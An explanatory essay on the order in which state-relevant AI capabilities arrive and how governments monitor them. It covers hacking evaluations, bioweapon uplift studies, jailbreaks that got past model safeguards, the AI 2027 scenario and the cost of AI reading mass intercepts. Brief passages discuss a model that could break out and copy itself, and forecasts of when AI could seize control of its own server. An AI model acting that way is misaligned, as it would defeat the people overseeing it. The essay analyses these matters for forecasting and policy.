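# Which State-Relevant AI Capabilities Arrive First, and How Governments Decide What to Monitor

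## What a state-relevant AI capability is, and how to tell when it has arrived

A state-relevant AI capability is something an AI system can do that changes what a government can do, or what others can do to it. Examples include reading millions of intercepted documents, hacking, code-breaking, persuading people, covertly manipulating an election, and helping someone make a biological weapon. States and their enemies did most of these things long before computers. AI changes how many people each task takes, how skilled they must be, and how much the task costs.

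A few public bodies try to track these capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government organisation that tests the most capable AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar testing inside the US Department of Commerce. The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret ones, so AI is both a tool for its work and a threat to it.

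A government can act on a capability ten years after it arrives, or before it arrives. People who claim that governments were slow or hasty often confuse the date a capability arrived with the date a government acted on it.

### Feared, wanted, or both

A state fears AI that could help with biological weapons or covertly manipulate its elections. It wants AI for mass document analysis, which means reading, sorting and linking more text than human staff could. It both fears and wants AI that can hack, break codes or persuade people.

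Hacking shows the mixture best. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which autonomous machines found and exploited flaws in one another's software while patching their own. Two months later the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, called AI "foundational to the future of cybersecurity", and the Defense Department later started a programme to scan and patch military systems automatically. *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (Center for a New American Security, 2018) recounts both events in a survey of national-security uses. Many of the technologies it covers can serve either attack or defence. For example, the language tools that tailor propaganda to an audience can also help to filter it out.

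Whether a capability is wanted or feared depends on whose side one takes. A government that wants bulk document reading for its own agencies fears its use by a rival's, and its citizens may fear its use at home. Governments have reason to publicise dangers and keep quiet about tools, so the public record is probably fuller for the capabilities they fear.

### Models, tests and thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do. The simplest kind is a set of questions that testers also give to human experts for comparison. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience score about 38%. Other evaluations give the model a task. In a cyber range, a mock network of computers, the model has to break in step by step, and testers record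 how far it gets.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, which is odds of 1 to 4, the model group's odds would be 1.175 to 1, or a success rate of about 54%. The result covers only writing the instructions, which is a different skill from carrying them out.

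Safeguards are technical measures a company uses to try to stop users from getting harmful help from a model. The company can train the model to refuse, use a second system to monitor conversations, and apply stricter limits to accounts that look risky. OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that used tricks to get round the refusals, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that works across many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it had tested. Finding one was getting harder, at least for biology. It took ten minutes of expert work on one model and over seven hours on another released six months later.

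A threshold is a level of capability at which a rule or a company policy requires someone to act. In June 2025, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security as its models approached the "high" threshold for biology in its own safety framework. Because capability rises more or less smoothly, deciding when a model has crossed a threshold is always partly a judgement, often made by the company that set the threshold.

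### Four dates

"When did AI learn to hack?" has at least four answers, because the question could be about any of these:

- Demonstration: an AI system first does the thing in public, at a stated level and under stated conditions. "Arrival" here means this date.
- Cheap use: people without special access or large budgets can do it routinely, outside a test.
- Notice: a government first acts or speaks in a way that treats the capability as real.
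- Monitoring: a government starts to measure the capability, or its use, on a standing basis.

Demonstrations usually have the clearest dates, but their conditions are the trickiest to interpret. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the same attack would take a human 20 hours. It then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's model broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168.

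The test conditions favored the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists them: safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute acknowledged in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that its results do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged. Testing without safeguards is reasonable, because they can fail and a government needs to know what an attacker could do when that happens. The missing security team is a more serious limitation, since an intruder whose activity is detectable for 15 hours may well get caught, though plenty of real companies have nobody watching either.

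Tests can also understate what a model can do. When AISI's staff spent two weeks improving one model's tools and instructions, its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, although the model itself had not changed. A failed test therefore shows only that these testers, with this much effort, did not get the model to do the task.

Company announcements need a second source. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", its framework's term for a very dangerous level of hacking ability, and AISI said its own results supported that rating for both this model and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested the predecessor on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. It also succeeded in every completed run on the hardest British range.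 Both results are sound, but either one alone would give a misleading picture of the model's ability.

The evidence for cheap use comes from prices and incident reports, and is less firm. On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, many of them using cheap open models, which anyone can download and run. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also said the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked. Ordinary hacking had become cheap, but nothing in the warning suggests that the feat in Zero Energy had. A date for cheap use therefore means little unless it specifies which capability became cheap.

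In late 2025, AISI cited outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. That lag is a rough guide to how long it may take for a demonstrated capability to become cheap to use. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of or anticipate a capability and when attackers can use it in practice.

An official public statement gives the latest possible date of notice, because officials may have known earlier in secret. According to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies until that report. Some officials therefore knew things for up to two years before outsiders could show that they knew. A public statement can still come well before the harm. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada,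 Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform hacking within months. In late September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. The NCSC's December 2026 statement, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, gave even plainer notice. By then AISI had been testing models for hacking ability for about three years.

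So monitoring can begin before a capability arrives. AISI began its evaluations in November 2023, when models could complete fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) had argued for this kind of monitoring in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They wrote that convening experts when a problem comes up was too slow, and that governments kept being caught off guard by technologies that had been in development for a decade. They distinguish measurement, which gathers information to reduce uncertainty, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time to show changes. A one-off inquiry is only measurement, and it can also measure the wrong thing, as American officials did in the 1960s.

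### Machine translation, 1954 to 1970

During the Cold War, American officials believed that translating hundreds of thousands of pages of Soviet technical literature into English would let them foresee Soviet advances in space technology and atomic physics (Pigott 1993). They had far too few translators, so they turned to machine translation.

The demonstration took place on 7 January 1954 at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences, and a computer printed them in English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how it worked. The machine held six rules and a dictionary of 250 items, each with number codes. A rule told it to check the codes on a neighbouring item, then choose between at most two English words or swap the word order. For example, it translated the stem "ugl-" as "angle" before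 the ending "-a" and as "coal" before "-ya". The team had chosen sentences to suit the system, with no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses, and had written special dictionary entries for the more impressive sentences that newspapers liked. The project's leader, Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, forecast working translation in important fields in "five, perhaps three, years".

Georgetown waited over two years for official support, until June 1956, when the National Science Foundation made a grant, apparently because Soviet researchers had taken up the idea. The money actually came from the CIA. Dostert had worked for the agency's wartime predecessor and was a friend of the CIA's director. Anyone relying on the public record at the time would have known when the support began but attributed it to the wrong agency.

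Routine use came later still, and its date depends on which system one counts. The US Air Force's foreign technology centre at Wright-Patterson base installed an IBM Russian-English system in 1964, according to Pedtke (1997). Its successor, Systran, entered Air Force use in 1969 according to its designer, Toma (1976), or in 1970 according to Hutchins (2014). These dates are ten to sixteen years after the demonstration, whereas Dostert had predicted three to five. The output was crude, but readers who wanted the gist of a Soviet paper put up with it. *Machine Translation at NAIC* (Bostad, 1995) describes the centre, after more than 30 years, as perhaps the foremost operational user of machine translation.

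Monitoring arguably began in April 1964, when a joint group of the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA set up a committee called ALPAC (Hutchins 1996). ALPAC was a one-off inquiry, though the joint group behind it was closer to a standing one. ALPAC's 1966 report, published by the National Academies, concluded that "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in immediate prospect. It defined machine translation as useful text with no human editing. Georgetown had needed editors in 1962, and the result was slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. The Air Force centre also edited its output, so by ALPAC's definition it was not doing machine translation during the years when it was building the operation that would outlast the Cold War.

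ALPAC's verdict helped reduce federal support for the research. Roberts (1974) found that the Defense Department had been putting in nearly $2.5 million a year in fiscal 1964, and that by autumn 1970 the federal government was supporting only five projects. ALPAC was right about the quality of the translations. It also compared working systems with the 1954 demonstration, which had needed no editing because its makers had picked the sentences. But it missed that an intelligence reader would accept a bad translation today over a good one next month. A working group of intelligence officials did assess how useful machine translation was "for the intelligence process", in a paper that the CIA released only in 2007.

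### Why order matters

Machine translation grew out of code-breaking, another capability on the list. Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose July 1949 memorandum launched the American research, had guessed without inside knowledge that governments had powerful new code-breaking machines. He reasoned that if a machine could decode a message without knowing its language, it might also translate a Russian article by treating it as English written in "strange symbols". Hutchins's *Fifty Years of the Computer and Translation* reprints the letter. The analogy turned out to be a poor guide to language, but it gave the translation project its idea. The project's early backers included an intelligence agency that already had a use for machine translation.

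A capability that arrives early changes who has power, and what tools exist, when the next one arrives. The research organisation Forethought has built a broader argument about sequence on this point. Whittlestone and Clark argue that a government that saw offensive security uses of AI developing much faster than defensive ones could act to correct the balance, but only if it was tracking both. In 2026 the order was fairly favourable to defenders. The Five Eyes issued a warning in June, software makers released patches at record rates over the following months, and the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. If cheap attack tools had spread before the warning, more of the vulnerabilities in the same software would still have been unpatched.

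## Forecasts of which capabilities would come first

Many people have forecast when AI will match humans at everything, but fewer have forecast the order in which particular capabilities would arrive before then. These forecasters disagree most about persuasion, which some expect before nearly every other capability and others expect after hacking, help with biological weapons and even the automation of AI research.

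### Persuasion first

In a November 2020 post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that what he called persuasion tools could badly damage a society's ability to reason before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can. Some ingredients already existed: advertisers tested messages on large audiences, and online platforms chose what billions of people read. In August 2021 he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", an imagined history of the next five years in which AI tools for propaganda and censorship spread early.

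The 2021 post has a good reputation for its other forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a later scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, credits the post with foreseeing models that reason in writing before they answer, sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million, but lists no successes about propaganda. It also acknowledges that the post got many things wrong.

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. He gave no date or method. An AI that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at persuasion, so superhuman persuasion cannot come later than superhuman general intelligence. His only substantive claim is therefore that the gap between them will be large. The prediction also does not rule out programming and hacking both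 coming before persuasion.

Neither man said what level of ability would count as success, so events up to December 2026 cannot settle who was right. Writing passable propaganda is much easier than out-arguing a skilled campaigner, and controlled experiments like those of 2026 are needed to tell where a model falls between the two.

### Checkable skills first

The opposing forecast is that AI will be superhuman at mathematics, programming and other checkable fields long before it is superhuman at persuasion, mainly because of how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A computer can test a program in seconds, so a company can collect millions of reliable scores. Scoring an attempt at persuasion is slow and expensive, because someone has to find out whether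 a person changed their mind, and perhaps whether the change lasted a month. A message that wins over one person may also annoy the next.

Another argument, based on evolution, is that superhuman persuasion is harder for AI to reach than superhuman algebra. Ancestors who could persuade others probably had more surviving children, so natural selection has been improving human persuasion for a very long time. It did nothing comparable for algebra, so the human skill an AI has to beat there is less refined.

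One reply is that a model could make its own feedback. If it can imitate a particular voter well enough, it can try a thousand arguments on the imitation and keep the ones that work. This would turn persuasion into the sort of problem that computers are good at, but if the imitation is inaccurate, the model will learn arguments that work on the imitation and may not work on the voter.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, doubts that the most charismatic humans are anywhere near the limit of charisma. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he compares charisma to sprinting. If human sprinters had reached a natural speed limit, many of them would be clustered at it. Instead there is a lone outlier, which suggests that the record depends on how many people have lived. He thinks the same holds for charisma, so it is probably possible to be much more charming than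 any human has been. Even if he is right, that doesn't establish how soon an AI will reach that level, so the feedback argument could still be right about the order in which capabilities arrive.

Hacking is one of the checkable skills, since it is clear whether an intruder has got into the machine. The forecast has done well there, as the results on Britain's Zero Energy test network show. The forecast about persuasion is harder to use, because a state might care about persuasion long before it is superhuman. A model that argues as well as an ordinary press officer and can hold a million conversations at once is already useful.

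### The order in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through several generations of models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people fed into it. The scenario's website rates the fictional models separately on skills such as hacking, politics and bioweapons. The narrative gives this order:

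| Date in the story | What the AI can do | What the US government does |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 is a good hacker and could substantially help someone design a biological weapon | Receives the company's assurance that the model will refuse |
| Late 2026 | AI is useful for military data analysis | The Defense Department hires OpenBrain for hacking, data analysis and research |
| February 2027 | Agent-2 hacks almost as well as the best humans, in thousands of copies | Moves AI from fifth to second on its priority list; orders cyberattacks on China's AI project after China steals the model |
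| July 2027 | Outside testers retrain Agent-3-mini to give amateurs effective bioweapon instructions | Fears that terrorists with a stolen copy could destroy civilisation |
| August 2027 | AI might beat intelligence agencies at propaganda | Defence officials seriously consider the possibility |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans | A joint committee of officials and company leaders gives it more freedom |

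The last row comes from the "race" ending, one of two that the team wrote.

Hacking comes early in the story because OpenBrain trains its models to write code in order to speed up AI research, and the same training makes them good hackers. Kokotajlo and colleagues apply the feedback argument to coding, which they call "an easy domain for procedural feedback". In the story, research judgement lags behind because its feedback takes longer and there is less data to learn from.

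Persuasion comes last in the 2025 story, but only at the superhuman level. Superhuman politicking arrives in November 2027, after Russian and Chinese propaganda bots have been at work for years. This difference in level partly explains the apparent reversal of Kokotajlo's earlier view. AI Futures Project also chose not to depict an AI that can persuade anyone of anything. Agent-5 gains influence through ordinary lobbying and good advice, and the team thinks the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Alexander reports that the team predicted superhuman persuasion only "weakly".

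He also made a more specific forecast, that AI would scare people with hacking before it scared them with bioterrorism. His reasons were that AI was improving especially fast at coding, that hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. The last two reasons concern how soon someone will use a capability rather than what AI can do, so he was forecasting when each capability would be easy to use and noticed more than when it would first exist. He expected this order to help with biological risk, because governments that had already faced hacking might have rules in place by the time AI mastered bioweapons.

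### How the scenario has fared

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where the scenario predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025 and the actual best was 74.5%. The scenario was about right on biological weapons. During 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic raised their official ratings of how much their models could help with such weapons. The graders were unsure about hacking, because models clearly gave human hackers strong help but nobody knew how well they could hack alone.

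Two months later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent scorecard, counts this as Agent-2's hacking ability arriving about a year early, though the gap from April 2026 to the start of 2027 is nine or ten months. The result also depends on which line of the scenario is used for comparison. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the scenario's timelines, instead matches Mythos Preview to the late-2025 description of Agent-1 as a good hacker, which would make it a few months late. FutureSearch also points out that Agent-2 could probably have broken out, copied itself and survived on its own, which Mythos Preview could not. "Early" is still the better verdict, because "a good hacker" understates a model that found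 flaws in every major browser, and because of later results on the British test network.

The tracker's wider claim, that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them, probably reflects a problem with the tests. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so the model must have had the coding ability, and SWE-bench scores had probably stopped tracking it. The tracker's overall tally is also weaker than it sounds. It marks 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, but only 3 of those are ahead, and another 22 are still emerging or not yet testable.

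The 65% figure can't be used to test the order, because a uniform slowdown delays every date without changing the sequence. For example, superhuman politicking would move from November 2027 to roughly spring 2029, but it would still come last. It is more informative when hacking runs early while a coding benchmark runs late, because this means the pace was uneven, and the gap between hacking and persuasion may be wider than in the story.

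Governments acted sooner than *AI 2027* (2025) forecast. FutureSearch notes that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, over a year before the scenario's fictional company, OpenBrain, signs its own. The Five Eyes warned about AI hacking in June 2026, eight months before the fictional cabinet takes an interest. Kokotajlo had also forecast government action too late in a 2021 post. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *AI 2027* pointed out that the earlier post dated American chip sanctions to 2024, but they came in 2022.

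Other events differed from the scenario. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a federal judge blocked the label. FutureSearch compares this with the scenario's purge of safety-minded staff at OpenBrain, but the two are only loosely similar, because in the scenario the government grows closer to its leading AI company.

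That shows the main weakness of scenario writing. The writer has to choose one path, so the story puts events in an order even if the writer has little confidence in it. Vivid detail then makes the order seem better supported than it is. The advantage is that a scenario gives dates, which is why people could check this one against what happened.

### Extrapolating from test results

The story's hacking dates are based on a calculation in *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025). It starts from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking contests that took the fastest human teams between two minutes and 25 hours each to solve. Dean fits an S-shaped curve to AI scores on the test and extends it, which puts the best internal model at 40% in December 2024, 80% a year later and 100% by December 2026.

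He then converts scores into a "hacking horizon", which is how long a top five-person team would need for tasks that an AI completes half the time, at no more than the team would cost. A perfect score means solving the 25-hour problems. But contest problems have already been checked to make sure they have a solution. Dean assumes that a real team would have to try about five approaches before one worked, so he divides by five and gets a horizon of five hours for December 2026.

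After that the test has no harder problems left, so Dean switches to another curve. He assumes that hacking ability rises with the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, which is itself a forecast. The horizon goes from 5 hours in December 2026 to 24 hours in April 2027, 400 hours in August and 200,000 hours in December 2027. For a team of five, the August figure amounts to 2,000 hours of work, as much as 250 top hackers do in an eight-hour day. These later numbers follow from the assumption that AI research will speed up enormously in 2027, not from any hacking test.

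The simulated attack that Mythos Preview completed in April 2026 provides a rough check on the earlier forecasts. The attack would take an estimated 20 hours for one person, or four hours for a team of five if the work divides evenly. Dean forecast five hours for December 2026, so the model was close to that level eight months early, though on a single task and with a success rate below half.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines several hacking tests into one index and finds Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend that had held since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Extending that line would have correctly predicted whether hacking or persuasion came first, but the predicted date for hacking would have been about half a year too late, which is a long time for a government that has to patch its computers.

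The assumed shape of the growth curve affects the forecast even more than the data do. The scenario's estimates for superhuman coding allow for growth in which each doubling of task length (how long a skilled person needs for the longest tasks a model can do) takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. A model that starts with one-minute tasks would then reach any high target at nearly the same date as one that starts with one-hour tasks. A reader raised this problem in the discussion of *AI 2027*, comparing starting points of 15 milliseconds and four hours. A member of the team disputed it at first but later agreed that the calculation gives unreasonable results when the starting point is very low.

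*Reevaluating AI 2027* rejects the accelerating curve and argues for steady exponential growth. It cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. This length rose from 30 minutes in April 2025 to 90 minutes in February 2026, which was slower growth than before. Mythos Preview then reached 186 minutes in April 2026, doubling the record in seven weeks, and one result like that is enough to change which curve seems to fit.

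Persuasion has no benchmark like Cybench, which includes human solving times for its tasks, so forecasters can't extrapolate progress in persuasion the same way. Extrapolation therefore gives good dates only for capabilities that are easy to measure, and forecasters have to guess about the rest.

### Asking experts for dates

Surveys can cover capabilities that no test measures. The largest recent one, run by the website AI Digest, asked 421 forecasters about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as fairly junior: 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the forecasters expected "high-level machine intelligence", machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. They predicted a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the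 result was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

A smaller group has repeatedly forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that does any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. By April, both had moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, because the length of tasks AI could complete in METR's tests was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. FutureSearch moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031.

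The 421 forecasters expected machines to do every job by 2030, while FutureSearch expected machines to master coding alone in 2031. These forecasts cannot both be right, because an AI that does every job can also code. The two groups disagree about how fast AI is moving, and that disagreement is large enough to hide any gap between capabilities. A single median for AGI or for coding also does not show whether hacking, persuasion or help with biological weapons would come first. To establish that order, a survey would have to ask the same people for a separate date for each, at a stated level of capability.

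In January 2025, Dean surveyed about ten security professionals on what length of hacking task an AI would have to master before it could seize control of the well-guarded server it runs on. The group's figure was 271 days of work by a top team. Dean then used his extrapolated curve to estimate that AI would reach that level around October 2027. This approach is sensible because security experts may judge difficulty better than dates, but the panel was small, and any error in the curve also affects the estimated date.

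### Reasoning from requirements and incentives

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) sketches three scenarios for which of AI's large effects could come first. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes little until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly, and the world suddenly faces superintelligence. In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents take on ever larger tasks, and growth and research speed up across many fields well before superintelligence arrives. In "epistemics first", AI gets built into the way people find information, make decisions and coordinate, and later systems connect to what is already in place.

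Forethought leans towards the last of these but says it is more confident that the question matters than that its answer is right. It offers five factors for judging sequence:

- Technical requirements: what the AI must be able to do.
- Attention and investment: who is pushing for it, and who might push back.
- Time-to-transformation: how long refinement, deployment and adoption take.
- Comparison: whether having one technology makes another likely to exist already.
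- Deliberate strategic effort: whether people try to speed one path up or slow another down.

Mass document analysis would probably come before persuasion because it is less technically demanding. A system that sorts a million intercepted messages and passes the most interesting thousand to a human is useful even if it often errs, just as crude translations of Soviet papers were useful to Air Force readers. Checking a sample of its work also takes little effort. To persuade strangers as well as a good human speaker does, a model must keep up a long exchange and judge a person it cannot see, with little feedback on whether it succeeded.

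Reading tools and persuasion are closer in how much investment they would attract. Intelligence agencies, law firms and banks will all pay for better reading tools. Advertisers and political campaigns will pay for persuasion, but companies that sell it openly can expect public anger and new rules, which could slow its development.

Persuasive AI faces fewer barriers to adoption than AI for analysing secret files. An agency that wants to use AI on secret files has to buy it, approve it for secure networks and connect it to old databases. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected bureaucracy to slow the Pentagon for this reason. A persuasive chatbot needs none of these steps because people already have it on their phones. However, people learn to distrust a new kind of message after seeing it a few times, and nobody knows how quickly this happens.

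To tailor a message to one person, a system first has to read what that person has written and work out what they care about. Personalised persuasion therefore requires a fair amount of document analysis, which a system can do without persuading anyone.

Deliberate effort could affect which capabilities come first, but it would mostly reinforce the tendency for document analysis to arrive before persuasion. Governments can fund document analysis for their own agencies and restrict persuasion by others. A government that wanted propaganda would instead try to develop persuasion sooner, and its work would be hard to see from outside.

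So document analysis should arrive first, while persuasion at a modest level could take less time to spread to ordinary users once it arrives. This forecast is testable, but the method is seriously flawed because Forethought gives no weights for its five factors. Someone who thinks adoption matters most could use the same factors and put persuasion first. The method is most useful for showing what a forecaster believes and for forecasting capabilities that have no test scores to extrapolate.

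### If general AI arrives fast

Some people think forecasting which capabilities will come first is a distraction. They argue that if AGI is coming soon and can do everything else, it hardly matters whether AI becomes good at hacking a year before it becomes good at persuasion. On this view, people should prepare for AGI and leave the rest until afterwards, when superhuman AI can help.

Forethought replies that this is a bet on the silent explosion and examines two beliefs that might justify the bet. The first is that progress will be too quick for lesser capabilities to spread before AGI. Forethought answers that existing systems already seem close to causing large changes, that technology rarely advances in huge jumps, and that people can adopt a new tool quickly once it is good enough. The second is that careful people have the most influence in a silent explosion, because few others will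 be paying attention. Forethought partly agrees but doubts that careful people are well placed to help in practice. It adds that early changes may be easier to improve, because they are easier to predict and people alive later can deal with the later ones.

Events in 2026 support the first answer. AI hacking changed what governments said and what software companies patched, without AGI. Kokotajlo's new median forecast of mid-2028 for automated coding counts against it, because it leaves less time for other capabilities to spread first.

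The order in which capabilities arrive would matter even if they arrived very quickly, as *AI 2027* illustrates. In its scenario, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in nine months, which is close to the case where order should matter least. Yet officials learn how well Agent-2 can hack in February 2027, and by August the White House has put soldiers and spies on OpenBrain's security team, wiretapped its employees and asked the Pentagon for plans to bomb Chinese data centres. If the officials had first learned that AI could manipulate politicians, they might have been less willing to let Agent-5 advise them.

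## Mass document analysis by governments

According to Forethought's factors, mass document analysis should arrive before persuasion, and governments did adopt it early. The US Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to an April 2026 court order that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reprinted. By then, AI could read documents at low cost. Finding the few messages that matter among millions is harder, and no agency has shown publicly that AI does it reliably.

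### From raw messages to leads

Suppose an agency intercepts a voice message in Urdu. The speaker tells a friend that Karim's delivery is on Thursday, at the same place as last time. Software transcribes the message and translates it into English. A language model then extracts the facts into a form: the person is Karim, the event is a delivery, the date is the Thursday after the recording, and the place is unknown. The programmers didn't have to foresee the word "delivery", because the instructions only ask for people, events, dates and places.

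The next step is to link this form to other forms, phone numbers, travel bookings and location records. If Karim's phone and the friend's phone were both in the same car park in March, that car park may be "the same place as last time". A model handles nicknames and variant spellings well, but it can also merge two different men called Karim, and that error then affects every later step.

After linking, the model ranks the messages. It scores each one against the agency's description of what it is looking for, such as possible weapons transfers, so that staff can read the highest-scoring ones first. The model can also summarize a 400-message conversation in a paragraph. An analyst can also type a question such as "Who has Karim met since March?" The system then searches the stored forms and messages and passes the best matches to the model, which writes an answer from them.

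The search is necessary because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. CloudPrice's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite* page lists a limit of a million tokens for that model, one of Google's cheaper ones. A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens hold about 5,000 messages of 150 words. An agency that collects ten million such messages a day would need 2,000 times that capacity. The model can't read the whole collection at once, so its answer will leave out any message the search misses.

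Older software could already do much of this. The Air Force had machine translation in the 1960s. In January 2022, an FBI specification described a tool to monitor social media continuously, search for keywords within an area, map linked accounts, and estimate people's emotions using word lists or language processing. The specification appears in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two civil liberties groups. The filing also covers Locate X, a commercial product that let US Special Operations Command draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it, and follow one of them.

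But those tools needed structured records or a list of search terms. A keyword filter for "bomb" catches film reviews and misses Karim's delivery. Language models can interpret sentences nobody anticipated, combine posts with browsing records and location trails, and answer questions from people who cannot write a database query. ACLU and CDT give the example of a purchased dataset of phone movements without names, where AI can match names to phones faster than any person could.

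### What the reading costs

Ten million messages of 150 words each come to 1.5 billion words. At 250 words a minute, that is 6 million minutes, or 100,000 hours, of reading. Finishing in one day would take 12,500 people reading for eight hours without a break. Even at $100 each, they would cost $1.25 million.

The same text is about 2 billion tokens for a language model. AI companies charge more for each token the model writes than for each token it reads. The table assumes that the model writes 20 tokens per message, enough for a score and a few words of explanation.

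| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Reading | Writing | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.15 / $1.25 | $300 | $250 | $550 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $1,500 | $750 | $2,250 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 |

The first row uses the lowest price among several providers. The other prices are those in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* in early December 2026. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash doubles in January 2027, although Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists a 50% discount for work submitted in batches. At the December price, the human readers cost more than 500 times as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

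The actual cost could be several times higher. Google charges for a model's reasoning at the same rate as its written output, so 500 tokens of reasoning about each message would add $18,750 a day on Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agency also can't send secret intercepts to a public service, so it has to pay for its own secure computers. Even with reasoning included, the human readers would cost about 60 times as much as the model.

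Ten million messages a day is a modest volume for a large agency. In 2014 *The Guardian* reported that the NSA was collecting nearly 200 million text messages a day. If they averaged 15 words, reading them all would have taken 25,000 people. At the December 2026 price, Gemini 3.8 Flash could read the same number for about $3,000 a day. People in 2014 had much of their privacy because nobody had time to read their messages, and they no longer have that protection.

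### False alarms

Suppose that 100 of the ten million messages matter, and that a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter finds 99 of the 100 but also flags 99,999 harmless messages, so only about one in a thousand flagged messages matters.

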